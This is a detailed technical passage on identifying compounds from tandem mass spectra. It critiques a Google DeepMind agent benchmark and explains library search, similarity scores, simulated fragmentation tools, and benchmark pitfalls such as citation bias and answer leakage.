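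The agent's nine failures in 300 attempts, a 97% success rate, could come from three spectra that it got wrong every time or from nine that it got wrong once each. A chemist who ran the agent three times and took the most common answer would get the right structure for all 100 spectra in the second case, but would still get three wrong in the first.

The correlation between attempts, r, determines how many independent results the 300 attempts are worth:

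effective number = 300 ÷ (1 + 2r)

If attempts on the same spectrum always agree, r is 1 and the effective number is 100. If r is 0.5, the effective number is 150, and the interval runs from about 93% to 99%. EconoTimes and IT之家 do not report how often the attempts agreed, so the interval for 100 spectra is the safest choice.

The calculation also assumes that Google DeepMind averaged over all attempts. Some AI tests instead count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Under that rule, an agent with a 69% chance of being right on each attempt could score 97% with three independent attempts, since 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97. EconoTimes describes the errors as shares of attempts, which suggests an average.

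The gain from the skills is too large to be due to chance. With only the internet, Argon and Carbon scored at most 75%. For 100 spectra, the 95% confidence interval around that score is about 66% to 82%, well below the 92% to 99% interval with the skills. It is less certain that the three models are equally accurate with the skills, although all scored 97%. Each missed only about three spectra, so a difference of a few points between Flash and the others could easily go undetected.

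### What the selection rules leave out

The interval accounts only for random variation in which spectra Google DeepMind sampled. It does not account for differences between these spectra and those in a real study, where nobody has checked in advance that an identification is possible.

The PubChem rule guaranteed that the right structure was available to find. REAL Space is hundreds of times as large as PubChem, so at most about 0.1% of its compounds can have a PubChem entry. Compounds that someone has made and measured are more likely to have one, but EconoTimes does not report how many failed the check.

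Every compound in the test had a PubChem entry, so the test cannot show how often the agent would recognise that a compound is missing from PubChem. Suppose that 60 of 100 signals in a soil sample come from compounds in PubChem, and that the agent correctly identifies 97% of those, or about 58. If it chose a wrong isomer from PubChem for each of the other 40, about 42 of its 100 answers would be wrong. If it recognised all 40 as missing from PubChem, only about two would be wrong.

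The rule requiring a minimum number of fragments removed another common difficulty, spectra with too few fragments to identify a molecule easily. Rare substances often give weak signals, in which only one or two fragments rise above the noise. Some molecules also break in only one main place, so even a strong signal gives little information about most of their structure. EconoTimes does not report the minimum or how many spectra fell below it.

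The 97% therefore applies to compounds that are in PubChem and whose spectra have enough fragments to work with. Many unidentified signals may come from such compounds, and an agent that could identify them reliably would save chemists a lot of work. However, most of those compounds have no public spectrum, while every compound in the test had one in MoNA.

### Whether the agent could look up the answers

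Each test spectrum came from a MoNA record that also names the compound. If the agent's usual library search included those records, it would have compared each spectrum with itself and found a nearly perfect match. A correct answer would then show that the agent can search a library, but not that it can interpret a spectrum.

MoNA's records are easy to reach through its website, which offers a spectrum search and bulk downloads, or through a query service for other programs. IT之家 describes internet access in the internet-only condition as restricted, which may mean that Google DeepMind blocked sites holding the answers. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes specifies what the restriction covered, or whether it also applied when the models had the skills, which normally search MoNA themselves.

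Blocking MoNA's website might not have been enough, because other sites hold copies of its data. RforMassSpectrometry, a project that develops mass spectrometry software for the programming language R, notes that the GNPS2 libraries include MoNA data. Users can download them from GNPS2 and the research archives Zenodo and Figshare. The public dataset of the benchmark *MassSpecGym* (2024) also includes spectra from MoNA. Whether these copies contain the Enamine spectra depends partly on when MoNA added those spectra.

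Blocking MassBank alone would have left MoNA accessible. Despite the similar names, MoNA is an independent resource run by the Fiehn Lab at the University of California, Davis (Neumann, 2025).

How much the 97% reveals about the agent's ability to interpret spectra depends on what Google DeepMind blocked:

| What the agent could not reach | How it could still have found the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By matching the test spectrum to its own MoNA record |
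| MoNA's website | By finding a copy of the record elsewhere |
| Every copy of the test record | By matching another laboratory's spectrum of the same compound |
| Every public spectrum of the compound | By testing PubChem structures against the fragments |

The third row describes a fair test of library searching, because chemists routinely identify a compound using someone else's spectrum of it. Only the fourth row would test how well the agent can identify the many compounds that are in PubChem but have no public spectrum.

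The results do not show which row applies. Flash's jump from under 25% to 97% could have come from the skills giving it a script that found the answers in MoNA, or from the skills making its formula calculations and fragment comparisons reliable. The frontier models' errors with only the internet do not show which row applies either, because a model can fail to find a record even when nothing blocks it.

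The 97% seems high for an agent that had to choose among isomers from their fragments. In the demonstration, five of the 845 isomers still seemed plausible at the last step. EconoTimes and IT之家 both report that some closely related structures require other measurements to tell them apart, such as retention time or nuclear magnetic resonance. If many of the test compounds had close isomers in PubChem, the agent would likely have failed on more than three of the 100. Library matches probably supplied many of the answers, unless most of the compounds had few similar isomers.

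Google DeepMind could resolve much of this using the agent's reports, which set out the evidence for each structure. It could count the correct answers that came from library matches and those that came from PubChem candidates, then give the accuracy for each group. High accuracy in the second group would be much stronger evidence that the agent can identify compounds with no public spectrum.

### Repeating the test

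News coverage in the days after the release repeated Google DeepMind's figures. No independent replication or assessment by outside chemists seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. Other laboratories can install the plugin, but to repeat the test they would also need the list of 100 spectra, the prompts, the mass tolerance and the list of blocked sites.

A laboratory could avoid leaked answers by measuring compounds that have no public spectrum and keeping the new spectra private until the test was over. Using some compounds that are in PubChem and some that are not would also show how often the agent detects that the right structure is missing. REAL Space would be a convenient source of both. A laboratory that ordered compounds on the day of the release would have received them between 16 and 23 December, given Enamine's usual delivery times.

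## Searching libraries of measured spectra

The Mass Spec Skills agent tries library search first. This is the oldest way to identify a compound from its mass spectrum, and the one chemists trust most, because it compares one measured spectrum with another and doesn't depend on a theory of how molecules break.

### The main libraries

Libraries also hold electron-ionisation (EI) spectra, which a program should not compare with tandem spectra. EI is an older technique in which a beam of electrons hits the vaporised molecule, charging it and breaking it up in one step. It works only for compounds that evaporate without decomposing.

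The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces the best-known library. NIST (2026) announced the latest edition, NIST26, on 9 June. Its tandem part has 3.2 million spectra of 68,635 compounds, a third more compounds than the 2023 edition, according to NIST. It averages about 47 spectra per compound because it covers several adducts, instruments and collision energies. About 2.6 million of the tandem spectra have accurate masses, and the rest are mostly low-resolution.

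The free libraries are much smaller. Neumann and colleagues counted 119,845 spectra in MassBank in 2025, 82.3% of them tandem. The MoNA and GNPS figures below are older and count the spectra that Li, Kind and colleagues downloaded for *Spectral entropy outperforms MS/MS dot product similarity for small-molecule compound identification* (2021). They included only the GNPS collections whose names begin with "GNPS".

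| Library | Measured tandem spectra | EI spectra | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST26 | 3.2 million (68,635 compounds) | 431,277 (382,180 compounds) | Sold through distributors |
| MassBank, 2025 | about 98,600 | most of a further 20,100 | Free |
| MoNA, 2021 | 142,903 | not counted | Free |
| GNPS, 2021 | 33,019 | not counted | Free |

MassBank has 18,529 compounds across all types of spectra. The rows cannot be added up, because GNPS and MoNA also carry MassBank's spectra. Some free records restrict how they can be used. MassBank's *Caffeine* (2024), a record from the instrument maker Waters, forbids commercial use, while Eawag's caffeine record in MoNA, *Spectrum EA030309 for Caffeine* (Stravs, Schymanski and Singer, 2014), allows any use with attribution.

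Two other collections look far larger. METLIN has high-resolution spectra of more than 931,000 compounds, according to Neumann and colleagues. In November 2026 the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics in China released version 1.0 of its Met-SC database. It combines 7.75 million reference spectra of 1.99 million compounds with 73 million spectra of unidentified compounds from biological samples, according to *大连化物所发布代谢组学数据库1.0版* (孙, 2026).

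孙 does not separate measured reference spectra from predicted ones. Met-SC lists 29 times as many compounds as NIST's tandem library, and its developers compiled the spectra from existing sources, so many are probably predictions. The Human Metabolome Database's *Database Statistics* lists measured gas chromatography spectra for 3,000 compounds and predicted ones for 74,944. A match to a predicted spectrum is weaker evidence because the prediction may be wrong.

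Measured spectra vary in quality too. Experienced mass spectrometrists examine every spectrum in NIST's library. Li and colleagues found that GNPS and MoNA may include a substantial share of spectra with noise or impurities, although these libraries cover more natural products and similar molecules.

### Comparing two caffeine spectra

Gatto, Rainer and Gibb list the peaks of two caffeine measurements in *Spectra* (2022), a guide to their software for handling mass spectra. One measurement can serve as the query and the other as the library record. A laboratory at Washington State University measured the library record on a QTOF at only 10 eV.

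A search program first selects the library records whose precursor has nearly the same m/z as the query's. The two caffeine precursors, at 195.0876 and 195.0864, differ by 6 ppm, so the record passes a 10 ppm filter. The program then usually removes very weak peaks. Removing peaks below 1% of the strongest peak's intensity leaves five peaks in the query and three in the record.

Next it pairs up peaks whose m/z values agree within a tolerance, here also 10 ppm:

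| Query m/z | Record m/z | Query intensity (a) | Record intensity (b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.0447 | none | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
| 83.0603 | none | 2.446 | 0 | 0 |
| 110.0712 | 110.0710 | 8.968 | 3.837 | 34.4 |
| 138.0662 | 138.0655 | 100 | 32.341 | 3,234.1 |
| 195.0876 | 195.0864 | 40.994 | 100 | 4,099.4 |

The cosine score treats each spectrum as an arrow with one dimension per peak and measures the angle between the two arrows:

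cosine = Σ(a × b) ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

It is 1 when the peaks have the same relative intensities and 0 when no peaks match. For the two caffeine spectra it is:

7,367.9 ÷ √(11,773.6 × 11,060.7) = 0.65

This is a mediocre score for two measurements of the same substance. Most of the difference comes from the precursor. At 10 eV most caffeine ions survived intact, so the precursor is the strongest peak in the record, whereas the fragment at 138 is the strongest in the query. If the program leaves out the precursor, which the mass filter has already used, the cosine rises to 0.999.

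The tolerance matters just as much. The peaks at 138 and 195 differ by slightly more than 5 ppm between the two spectra, so at a 5 ppm tolerance only the small peak at 110 would match and the cosine would fall to 0.003. When the spectra come from different instruments, the tolerance has to cover the errors of both.

An error in the library can have the same effect. Gatto and colleagues' software gave this pair only 0.18 because their copy of the record has the precursor at 195.9864, where it matches nothing. NMRFAM's *Outputs for Caffeine; LC-ESI-QTOF; MS2; CE 10 ev* gives 195.0864 for the same measurement, so the 9 after the decimal point is almost certainly a misprint. With the correct value, Gatto and colleagues' version of the formula, which takes square roots of the intensities first and squares the result, gives 0.74.

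### Spectral entropy

Because the cosine multiplies intensities, a few strong peaks dominate it. This makes related molecules hard to tell apart when they share their strongest fragment. For example, ATP and ADP, which cells use to carry energy, both have their strongest peak at m/z 136.062, from the adenine they share, and the peaks that distinguish them are weak.

Li and colleagues designed a score that gives weak peaks more influence. It uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how evenly the intensity is spread over the peaks:

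S = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each peak's share of the total intensity. A spectrum with a single peak has an entropy of 0, and one with n equally strong peaks has an entropy of ln n. To compare two spectra, the program mixes them in equal parts and calculates how much more spread out the mixture is than the originals:

similarity = 1 − (2 × S(mixture) − S(query) − S(record)) ÷ ln 4

Identical spectra score 1, since mixing them changes nothing, and spectra with no peaks in common score 0.

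Before this step, the program boosts the weak peaks in any spectrum with an entropy below 3. It raises each intensity to the power 0.25 + 0.25 × S, then rescales the intensities to add up to 1. The caffeine query has an entropy of 0.933, so the power is 0.483, and the peak at 69.0447 grows from 1.7% of the total to 7.4%. The adjusted entropies are 1.373 for the query, 0.974 for the record and 1.247 for the mixture:

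1 − (2 × 1.247 − 1.373 − 0.974) ÷ 1.386 = 0.89

| Caffeine query against caffeine record | Cosine | Entropy similarity |
|---|---|---|
| With the precursor peak | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Without the precursor peak | 0.999 | 0.85 |

Entropy similarity handles the difference in collision energy much better than the cosine does. When the precursor peak is removed, though, it gives a lower score than the cosine, because the query's weak peaks at m/z 69 and 83 are missing from the library record and now count for more.

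Li and colleagues tested 43 similarity scores on 434,287 spectra of 25,138 molecules from NIST's 2020 library. They compared each spectrum with all the others within 10 ppm of its precursor mass, about 25.6 million pairs in total, and counted a match as correct if the first block of the InChIKey agreed. They then measured how well each score separated correct matches from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy similarity came first with 0.958, and 27 of the scores beat the ordinary cosine. Entropy similarity also stayed ahead when the team added random noise peaks, while a single intense noise peak sharply reduced the cosine.

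A second test used a study of the human upper gut in which chemists had identified 770 compounds by hand. At a threshold of 0.75, entropy similarity gave 26 wrong matches (5.8%) and the cosine gave 50 (9.6%). Li and colleagues removed the precursor for entropy similarity but kept it for the cosine, so some of the improvement may come from that. If the percentages are shares of all matches, the cosine also returned about 50 more correct ones. The same threshold can be stricter for one score than for another, so the first test is better evidence for entropy similarity.

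### Why a high score can point to an isomer

A wrong molecule can score highly because isomers can have nearly identical spectra. In the NIST test, about 15% of matches at an entropy similarity of 0.9 were wrong for spectra with an entropy above 1. For lower-entropy spectra, which contain less information, over 23% were wrong. For example, guanosine, one of the building blocks of RNA, gives only one abundant fragment, so there is little to compare.

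Raising the score threshold above 0.95 increased the share of wrong matches, because many of the remaining matches were isomers that tandem spectra cannot separate. About 30% of the wrong matches scoring above 0.75 differed from the right molecule by one bond, such as a methoxy group attached at a different place on a ring, and another 21.5% differed by two bonds. When Li and colleagues counted the one-bond isomers as correct, the error rate at a score of 0.9 fell below 10% for spectra with an entropy between 1 and 3.

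Whether that is good enough depends on what the chemist needs to know. A one-bond isomer may be enough to identify the family of compounds in a sample, but it could be a different drug. Li and colleagues recommend considering several molecules with close scores, not only the best one, and adding other evidence such as retention time.

### Estimating how many matches are wrong

Li and colleagues could count errors because they knew the right answers. Chemists in a real study don't know them, so they need another way to estimate the false discovery rate, the share of accepted matches that are wrong.

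One way to estimate how many matches are wrong is to also search a library of fake spectra, called decoys. Any match to a decoy must be wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many wrong matches to expect from the real library. For example, if 400 spectra match the real library above a certain score and 20 match an equally large decoy library above that score, about 20 of the 400 are probably wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 5%.

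The decoys have to look realistic, or they will attract too few matches. Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues (2017), in *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching*, made them by rearranging fragmentation trees. Their method keeps the pieces that a molecule loses but starts the tree from a different fragment. For caffeine, a tree that starts from the other end loses carbon monoxide before methyl isocyanate instead of after it:

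195.0877 − 27.9949 = 167.0928

167.0928 − 57.0215 = 110.0713

The decoy has a peak at 167.0928, which neither of the caffeine spectra above contains, but the loss that produces it is chemically plausible.

Scheubert and colleagues applied this method to 70 public data sets from people, microbes, plants and marine organisms. They compared the results with the default settings in GNPS, which require a cosine of at least 0.7 and at least six matching peaks. The defaults were too strict for 82% of the data sets and too lenient for 13%. With thresholds set for a 1% false discovery rate, the number of matches rose by 139% on average, but the change ranged from a 92% drop to a 58-fold increase.

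The right threshold also depends on how many peaks must match. For a 1% false discovery rate, Scheubert and colleagues usually needed a minimum cosine of 0.50 to 0.60 when they required eight matching peaks, and 0.85 to 0.95 when they required only two. The caffeine record above has too few peaks to pass the GNPS defaults, however well they match.

The 1% is probably too low. When Scheubert and colleagues checked their estimates against spectra of known compounds, the estimated rate was close to zero even where the true rate was nearly 5%. Isomers are again the reason. If the library lacks the right compound but contains a close isomer, the isomer gets a high score that a decoy rarely reaches. A chemist should therefore not take the 1% literally, though the method can still show that one threshold does not suit every study.

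### When the compound is not in the library

Li and colleagues searched NIST's 2020 library for 37,299 spectra of natural products to measure how often a library lacks the right compound. For 56% of the spectra, the library had nothing with the right precursor mass. This failure is fairly harmless, because the program returns no match and the chemist knows to try something else.

Of the 16,059 spectra with candidates, about 3,900 (24.5%) had only wrong ones, even counting one-bond isomers as right. Only about a third of the original spectra had an acceptable answer in the library. Fewer than 10% of matches with an entropy similarity of at least 0.75 were wrong, compared with about 15% of matches with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A good score and a strict threshold can therefore reject many false candidates, but they cannot identify compounds that are missing from the library.

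NIST26 would probably cover more of these natural products, since it has far more compounds. But a larger library also contains more isomers that a program could mistake for the right answer.

Chemists can still use a library to look for relatives of a missing compound. The modified cosine drops the precursor filter and lets two peaks match in either of two ways. They can have the same m/z, or they can differ by exactly as much as the two precursors do. Suppose the unknown is theophylline and the library has caffeine but not theophylline. The precursors differ by one CH2 unit:

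195.0877 − 181.0720 = 14.0157

Theophylline's fragment at 124.0505 has no counterpart in the caffeine spectrum, so the ordinary cosine would leave it unmatched. Adding 14.0157 gives 138.0662, caffeine's main fragment. Both fragments form when the molecule loses methyl isocyanate, and caffeine's keeps the extra methyl group. The program counts the two peaks as a match and applies the usual cosine formula, using each peak only once.

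GNPS uses the modified cosine to link related spectra into networks, so that one identified compound can help identify its neighbours. NIST's search program has a similar function called hybrid search. Both work best when the two molecules differ in one place. If they differ in two, some fragments carry only part of the mass difference, so they match neither at the same mass-to-charge ratio nor when shifted by the full difference.

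The result is a lead rather than an identification, because paraxanthine also gives the fragment at 124 and would match caffeine the same way theophylline does. A chemist would learn that the unknown is probably caffeine without one of its methyl groups, but not which one is missing.

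## Testing database structures by simulated fragmentation

If no library holds a spectrum of theophylline, a library search can at most find caffeine as a related compound. But PubChem lists theophylline's structure, and software can predict how that structure might break apart and compare the result with the measured peaks. MetFrag, one of the programs the Mass Spec Skills agent calls, calculates only the masses of the possible pieces. CFM-ID, ICEBERG and GLACIER also predict how strong each peak should be, which gives a complete spectrum to compare with the measured one.

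### Retrieving the candidates

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) introduced MetFrag in *In silico fragmentation for computer assisted identification of metabolite mass spectra*. The program first retrieves every structure in a database that has the right mass, or the right formula if the chemist knows it. For naringenin, a compound found in grapefruit, a search with a 10 ppm mass window returned 15 candidates from KEGG, a database of about 16,000 mostly biological compounds, and 736 from PubChem.

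The task gets harder as PubChem grows. *MetFrag relaunched* (Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues, 2016), which describes a rebuilt version of the program, reports the original version's results on 102 compounds. With the 2006 version of PubChem, each compound had 338 candidates on average, and the correct structure had a median rank of 8. With the 2009 version, the average rose to 2,508 candidates and the median rank worsened to 31.5.

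Knowing the formula shortens the list of candidates considerably. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) found in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, an audit of the MassSpecGym benchmark, that a random guess was right 0.43% of the time among candidates matched only by mass and 12.98% of the time among those with the right formula. But searching with a wrong formula excludes the right structure, so Ruttkies and colleagues advise searching by mass when more than one formula is plausible.

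### Breaking caffeine by hand

MetFrag treats a molecule as a network of atoms and cuts its bonds one after another. Cutting one bond splits the molecule in two unless the bond is in a ring, so MetFrag cuts ring bonds two at a time. It then cuts the pieces again, stopping after two rounds by default. For a spectrum in positive mode, it adds the mass of a proton to each piece and looks for a peak at that value.

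Chemists number the atoms of caffeine's six-membered ring from 1 to 6. Nitrogens 1 and 3 each carry a methyl group, and carbons 2 and 6 each carry an oxygen. Cutting the bond between nitrogen 1 and carbon 6 and the bond between carbon 2 and nitrogen 3 frees a piece with the formula CH3NCO, which is methyl isocyanate. The rest of the molecule explains caffeine's main fragment:

194.0804 − 57.0215 = 137.0589

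137.0589 + 1.0073 = 138.0662

In the second round, one more cut between carbons 5 and 6 frees carbon monoxide and leaves the fragment at 110.0713.

Two other pairs of cuts release methyl isocyanate, one removing nitrogen 1 with carbon 6 and the other removing nitrogen 3 with carbon 2. All three remainders have the same mass, and MetFrag uses the one whose cuts require the least energy.

### The score

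Each peak that matches a piece adds to the candidate's score. In the 2016 version the formula is:

fragment score = Σ (relative mass^1.84 × relative intensity^0.59 ÷ bond energy^0.47)

Bond energy here is the total for all the bonds the program cut to make the piece. A peak adds more to the score if it is heavy and intense, and less if making its piece meant breaking many or strong bonds. Ruttkies and colleagues chose the exponents by trying different values on a separate set of spectra. Finally, the program divides every score by the highest on the list, so the best candidate gets 1.

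For a rough calculation, a single carbon–nitrogen bond takes about 305 kilojoules per mole to break and a single carbon–carbon bond about 347. Caffeine's fragment at 138 needs two carbon–nitrogen cuts, or 610, and the one at 110 needs a carbon–carbon cut as well, or 957. In the caffeine query from the previous section, the peak at 138 is 11 times as strong as the one at 110:

| Why the peak at 138 counts for more | Factor |
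|---|---|
| Higher intensity | 4.1 |
| Higher mass | 1.5 |
| Fewer broken bonds | 1.2 |
| All three multiplied | about 7.8 |

### Where cutting bonds misleads

Wolf and colleagues did not try to reproduce the real chemistry of fragmentation, only to get enough clues to rank structures. The isomers of theobromine show how far this goes. Theobromine loses isocyanic acid (HNCO) to give a peak at 138.0662, and all three isomers can explain that peak:

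| Candidate | What the program removes | Bonds cut | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theobromine | NH and the CO next to it | 2 | 610 |
| Paraxanthine | NH and the CO next to it | 2 | 610 |
| Theophylline | CO from one ring and NH from the other | 4 | 1,262 |

To produce this peak, theophylline would have to lose two separate pieces from two rings while the rest stayed intact, which is chemically implausible. Yet the peak's score falls by only about 30%, because the exponent of 0.47 reduces the penalty. This helps explain why implausible candidates did so well in Google DeepMind's demonstration.

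Paraxanthine and theobromine explain the peak at 138 equally well, but theobromine better explains the peak at 110 because its fragment can lose the remaining CO with one more cut. In paraxanthine, that CO sits in the middle of the fragment, so removing it would split the fragment in two.

The program can also miss real fragments. Water is not a connected piece of most molecules, since the OH group and the extra hydrogen come from different places. MetFrag therefore has special rules for five common losses, including water and ammonia. The water rule looks for an OH group with another hydrogen nearby. Hypoxanthine loses water, but chemists usually draw it without an OH group, so the rule would miss this loss. The review *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* notes that programmers have to add such rearrangements one by one, and usually add only a few important ones.

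### Predicting the whole spectrum

MetFrag doesn't predict which of the possible pieces will form, so a candidate that should have given a strong peak at m/z 150 isn't penalized if the spectrum has no such peak. A program that predicts intensities can take the missing peak into account.

CFM-ID was an early program of this sort. It learned from measured spectra how likely each break is, and it follows the molecule through a chain of breaks to estimate how much of each fragment results. Ruttkies and colleagues compared it with MetFrag on 473 spectra of environmental pollutants, mainly drugs and pesticides. The candidates were all the PubChem structures with the right formula:

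| Program | Right structure ranked first | Computing time per spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| MetFrag | 30 (6%) | 54 seconds |
| CFM-ID | 43 (9%) | 150 minutes |
| Both combined | 62 (13%) | not measured |

These counts are strict because a correct structure that tied with others got the worst of the tied ranks. The combination did better than either program alone, which suggests that the two programs make different mistakes.

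CFM-ID was also slow to train. Goldman, Li and Coley (2023), in *Generating Molecular Fragmentation Graphs with Autoregressive Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that training it on about 300,000 spectra would take three months on a 64-core computer. Their program, ICEBERG, uses two neural networks. The first picks the atoms around which the molecule is likely to break, so the program doesn't have to try every cut. The second predicts the intensity of each fragment's peak.

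Measured spectra do not show which part of a molecule produced each peak, so Goldman and colleagues used MAGMa, another bond-cutting program, to create training examples for the first network. They acknowledge that MAGMa probably assigned some peaks to the wrong fragments. ICEBERG still ranked the right structure first for 29% of spectra in a set of natural products, compared with 20% for the next best program.

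Wang, Manjrekar and colleagues (2025) improved ICEBERG in *Neural Spectral Prediction for Structure Elucidation with Tandem Mass Spectrometry* so that it accounts for collision energy and handles negative mode. The first network allows up to three rounds of breaking and passes the 100 most probable fragments to the second. The second network predicts 26 intensities for each fragment, because a fragment can gain or lose up to six hydrogen atoms and may or may not keep the ion that gave the molecule its charge. The program then ranks the candidates by the entropy similarity between the predicted and measured spectra.

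The improved ICEBERG ranked possible structures for protonated molecules in NIST's 2020 library, with PubChem isomers as the other candidates. It put the right structure first 40.0% of the time and in the top ten 92% of the time. It put the right structure first only 33.5% of the time when the test molecules had different core frameworks from the training molecules, a test closer to what a chemist faces with an unfamiliar compound.

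The team also used ICEBERG on unknown signals from real samples:

| Compound | Where the signal came from | PubChem candidates | ICEBERG's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercynine | Blood plasma | 8,413 | 1 |
| LPC 19:0, a lipid | Blood plasma | 55 | 2 |
| GABA-Arg | Patients in a meningitis study | 61 | 1 |
| Carbendazim | A pesticide breaking down in water | 4,790 | 1 |

In each case the team obtained the pure compound and confirmed that its retention time and spectrum matched. These identifications are strong, but they are successes the team chose to present, so they do not give a success rate. Chemists also contributed to some of them. For the lipid, the team preferred the second-ranked structure because it contained a group typical of a known lipid family.

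*GLACIER* (Wang, Wang and Coley, 2026) replaces ICEBERG's two networks with one, using an approach borrowed from software that finds objects in photographs. The network picks out a molecule's likely fragments and their peaks in a single step, which makes it nearly eight times as fast as ICEBERG.

### Accuracy on the same candidate lists

MassSpecGym allows a direct comparison of ICEBERG and GLACIER. Liu and colleagues ran both on its 17,556 test spectra. Each spectrum came with up to 256 candidates, all PubChem structures with the right formula:

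| Method | Right structure first | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.06% | 27.74% |
| ICEBERG | 36.18% | 78.83% |
| GLACIER | 39.47% | 80.46% |

GLACIER's developers report a much higher 70.0% on MassSpecGym. About half of the test spectra have no recorded collision energy, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate it. Those estimates could explain some of the gap, but a gap this large may also mean that the spectra or candidate lists differed. The 39.47% is the safer figure to use because the audit describes its candidate lists and applied the same rules to every method. Two of GLACIER's three developers also worked on the audit, so it is not a hostile assessment.

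A program can sometimes pick the right molecule from a candidate list by how the list was written, without using the spectrum. In the original MassSpecGym lists, the right answers kept the SMILES style of the repositories they came from, while the software RDKit had rewritten all the wrong answers in a uniform style. Liu and colleagues trained a program to spot the string whose style differed, without showing it any spectra, and it was right 99.66% of the time. After they rewrote every string in the same style, it was right 8.20% of the time. The audit found evaluation problems of various kinds in at least 18 of 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark.

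In *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026) used the corrected benchmark to measure how much simulated bond cutting adds to a modern neural network. They did not give their system the formula, so each candidate list contained up to 256 structures with roughly the right mass. The network ranked the whole list. The system then reordered the top candidates, partly by checking which peaks a few cuts to each structure could explain, much as MetFrag does.

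The full system ranked the right structure first for 31.05% of spectra. The detailed evidence from simulated bond cutting added 2.5 percentage points over a version that used only the earlier scores and a simpler measure of how many peaks each candidate explained. A separate model that was given no spectra still ranked the right structure first 7.87% of the time, many times more often than guessing would, because compounds with measured spectra are not a random sample of PubChem.

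### How citation counts raise the success rate

Chemists measure spectra of compounds they can buy, make or find in nature, and these are usually compounds that others have written about. A program can exploit this by preferring well-known candidates. Liu and colleagues ignored the spectrum and ranked the candidates in PubChem's default order. This put the right structure first 49.98% of the time, more often than ICEBERG or GLACIER did.

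MetFrag deliberately uses such metadata, meaning information about a compound that does not come from the spectrum. Its 2016 version can count the patents and PubMed articles that mention each candidate, then divide each count by the highest on the list. It can also use retention time if the chemist supplies the retention times of some known compounds. MetFrag then works out how retention time depends on greasiness and checks whether each candidate is about as greasy as the unknown. The review *AI redefines mass spectrometry chemicals identification* strongly recommends this, although it takes some extra work.

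The program adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight:

final score = 0.5 × fragments + 0.2 × retention time + 0.3 × references

Ruttkies and colleagues suggest these weights as defaults. They tested the different kinds of evidence on the same 473 spectra, again with candidates from PubChem:

| Evidence | Right structure ranked first |
|---|---|
| Retention time only | 10 (2%) |
| Fragments only | 30 (6%) |
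| Fragments and retention time | 53 (11%) |
| References only | 311 (66%) |
| Fragments and references | 322 (68%) |
| All three, equal weights | 325 (69%) |
| All three, best weights | 336 (71%) |

Reference counts alone identified ten times as many compounds as the fragments did, and adding the fragments identified only 11 more compounds. The increase from 6% to 71% therefore mostly reflects how well known the test compounds were. They were commercial drugs and pesticides, and some of their breakdown products.

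The herbicide terbutylazine illustrates the trade-off. MetFrag's fragment score ranked an obscure isomer first, at 1.0 against 0.958 for terbutylazine. The database ChemSpider listed 286 references for terbutylazine and only 4 for the isomer, so the reference score moved terbutylazine, the correct answer, into first place. If the sample had contained the isomer instead, the reference score would have moved the correct answer out of first place.

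Preferring a widely used herbicide is reasonable when a water sample comes from a river downstream of farmland. The preference harms a search for something new, such as an unreported drug metabolite, because a new compound has no references. It would probably also help little with the made-to-order Enamine compounds in Google DeepMind's test, since few people have written about them.

Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) took the idea to its extreme in a parody, *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra*. They combined the results of a serious identification program with irrelevant facts from the database, such as a compound's melting point and the number of words in its description that start with a particular letter. Only compounds that somebody has studied have a recorded melting point or a long description, so these facts also favour well-known compounds.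 A success rate that depends on such metadata is a poor measure of how well a program identifies compounds from their spectra.

### A predicted library of fentanyls

Citation counts cannot help identify a molecule that drug makers have altered so that forensic laboratories will not recognise it. All variants of the opioid fentanyl share a core, but chemists can change the groups around it almost endlessly. *A new method could spot fentanyl variants no one has cataloged yet* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that researchers predicted chemical signatures for over a billion possible fentanyls, about ten times as many compounds as PubChem lists.

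Science News' *The opioid offensive* describes researchers who split known variants into fragments on a computer and recombined the fragments in new ways. They used machine learning to predict what each combination would look like in mass spectrometry and other techniques. Tests on samples gave promising results for forensic laboratories.

When spectra are predicted in advance, a laboratory can search them like an ordinary library instead of simulating thousands of candidates for every new sample. Forensic laboratories already had a smaller collection of this kind. *Deep Learning-Enabled MS/MS Spectrum Prediction Facilitates Automated Identification Of Novel Psychoactive Substances* describes NPS-MS, a website with 24.5 million predicted spectra for about 8.7 million possible designer drugs.

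A library of a billion related molecules must contain many isomers, and moving one methyl group may barely change the predicted spectrum. A match would therefore be better evidence that a pill contains some kind of fentanyl than of which kind it contains. That may be enough for a warning, but a laboratory would need a pure sample of the compound to confirm the exact structure. An opioid with a different core would not be in the library.

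### The CASMI contests

Developers usually choose their own test spectra, which makes their results hard to compare. In the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification (CASMI), all participants work on the same spectra, and only the organisers know which compounds produced them. The contest has run six times since 2012.

*Applying Tandem Mass Spectral Libraries for Solving the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification* describes an entry in the contest's first year that relied on measured spectra. Searching four libraries led to answers for 5 of 12 challenges, three of which were correct. None of the libraries had a spectrum of 1-aminoanthraquinone, and a search of one gave a related compound a perfect score of 1.0.

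Simulated fragmentation can be used to test compounds that the libraries lack. But Ruttkies and colleagues note that the winners of the early contests used many sources of information, not simulated fragmentation alone. They also note that searching a small, specialised database greatly improved the chance of ranking the right answer highly.

A newer system, MetaboAnnotate, uses several AI agents and combines the votes of three fragmentation programs. According to Asher and colleagues, it ranked the correct structure first for 36.5% of the 2016 contest's spectra and 28.2% of those from 2022. GLACIER's 39.47% on MassSpecGym is in the same range, though the spectra and candidates differ.

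## How SIRIUS and CSI:FingerID rank structures

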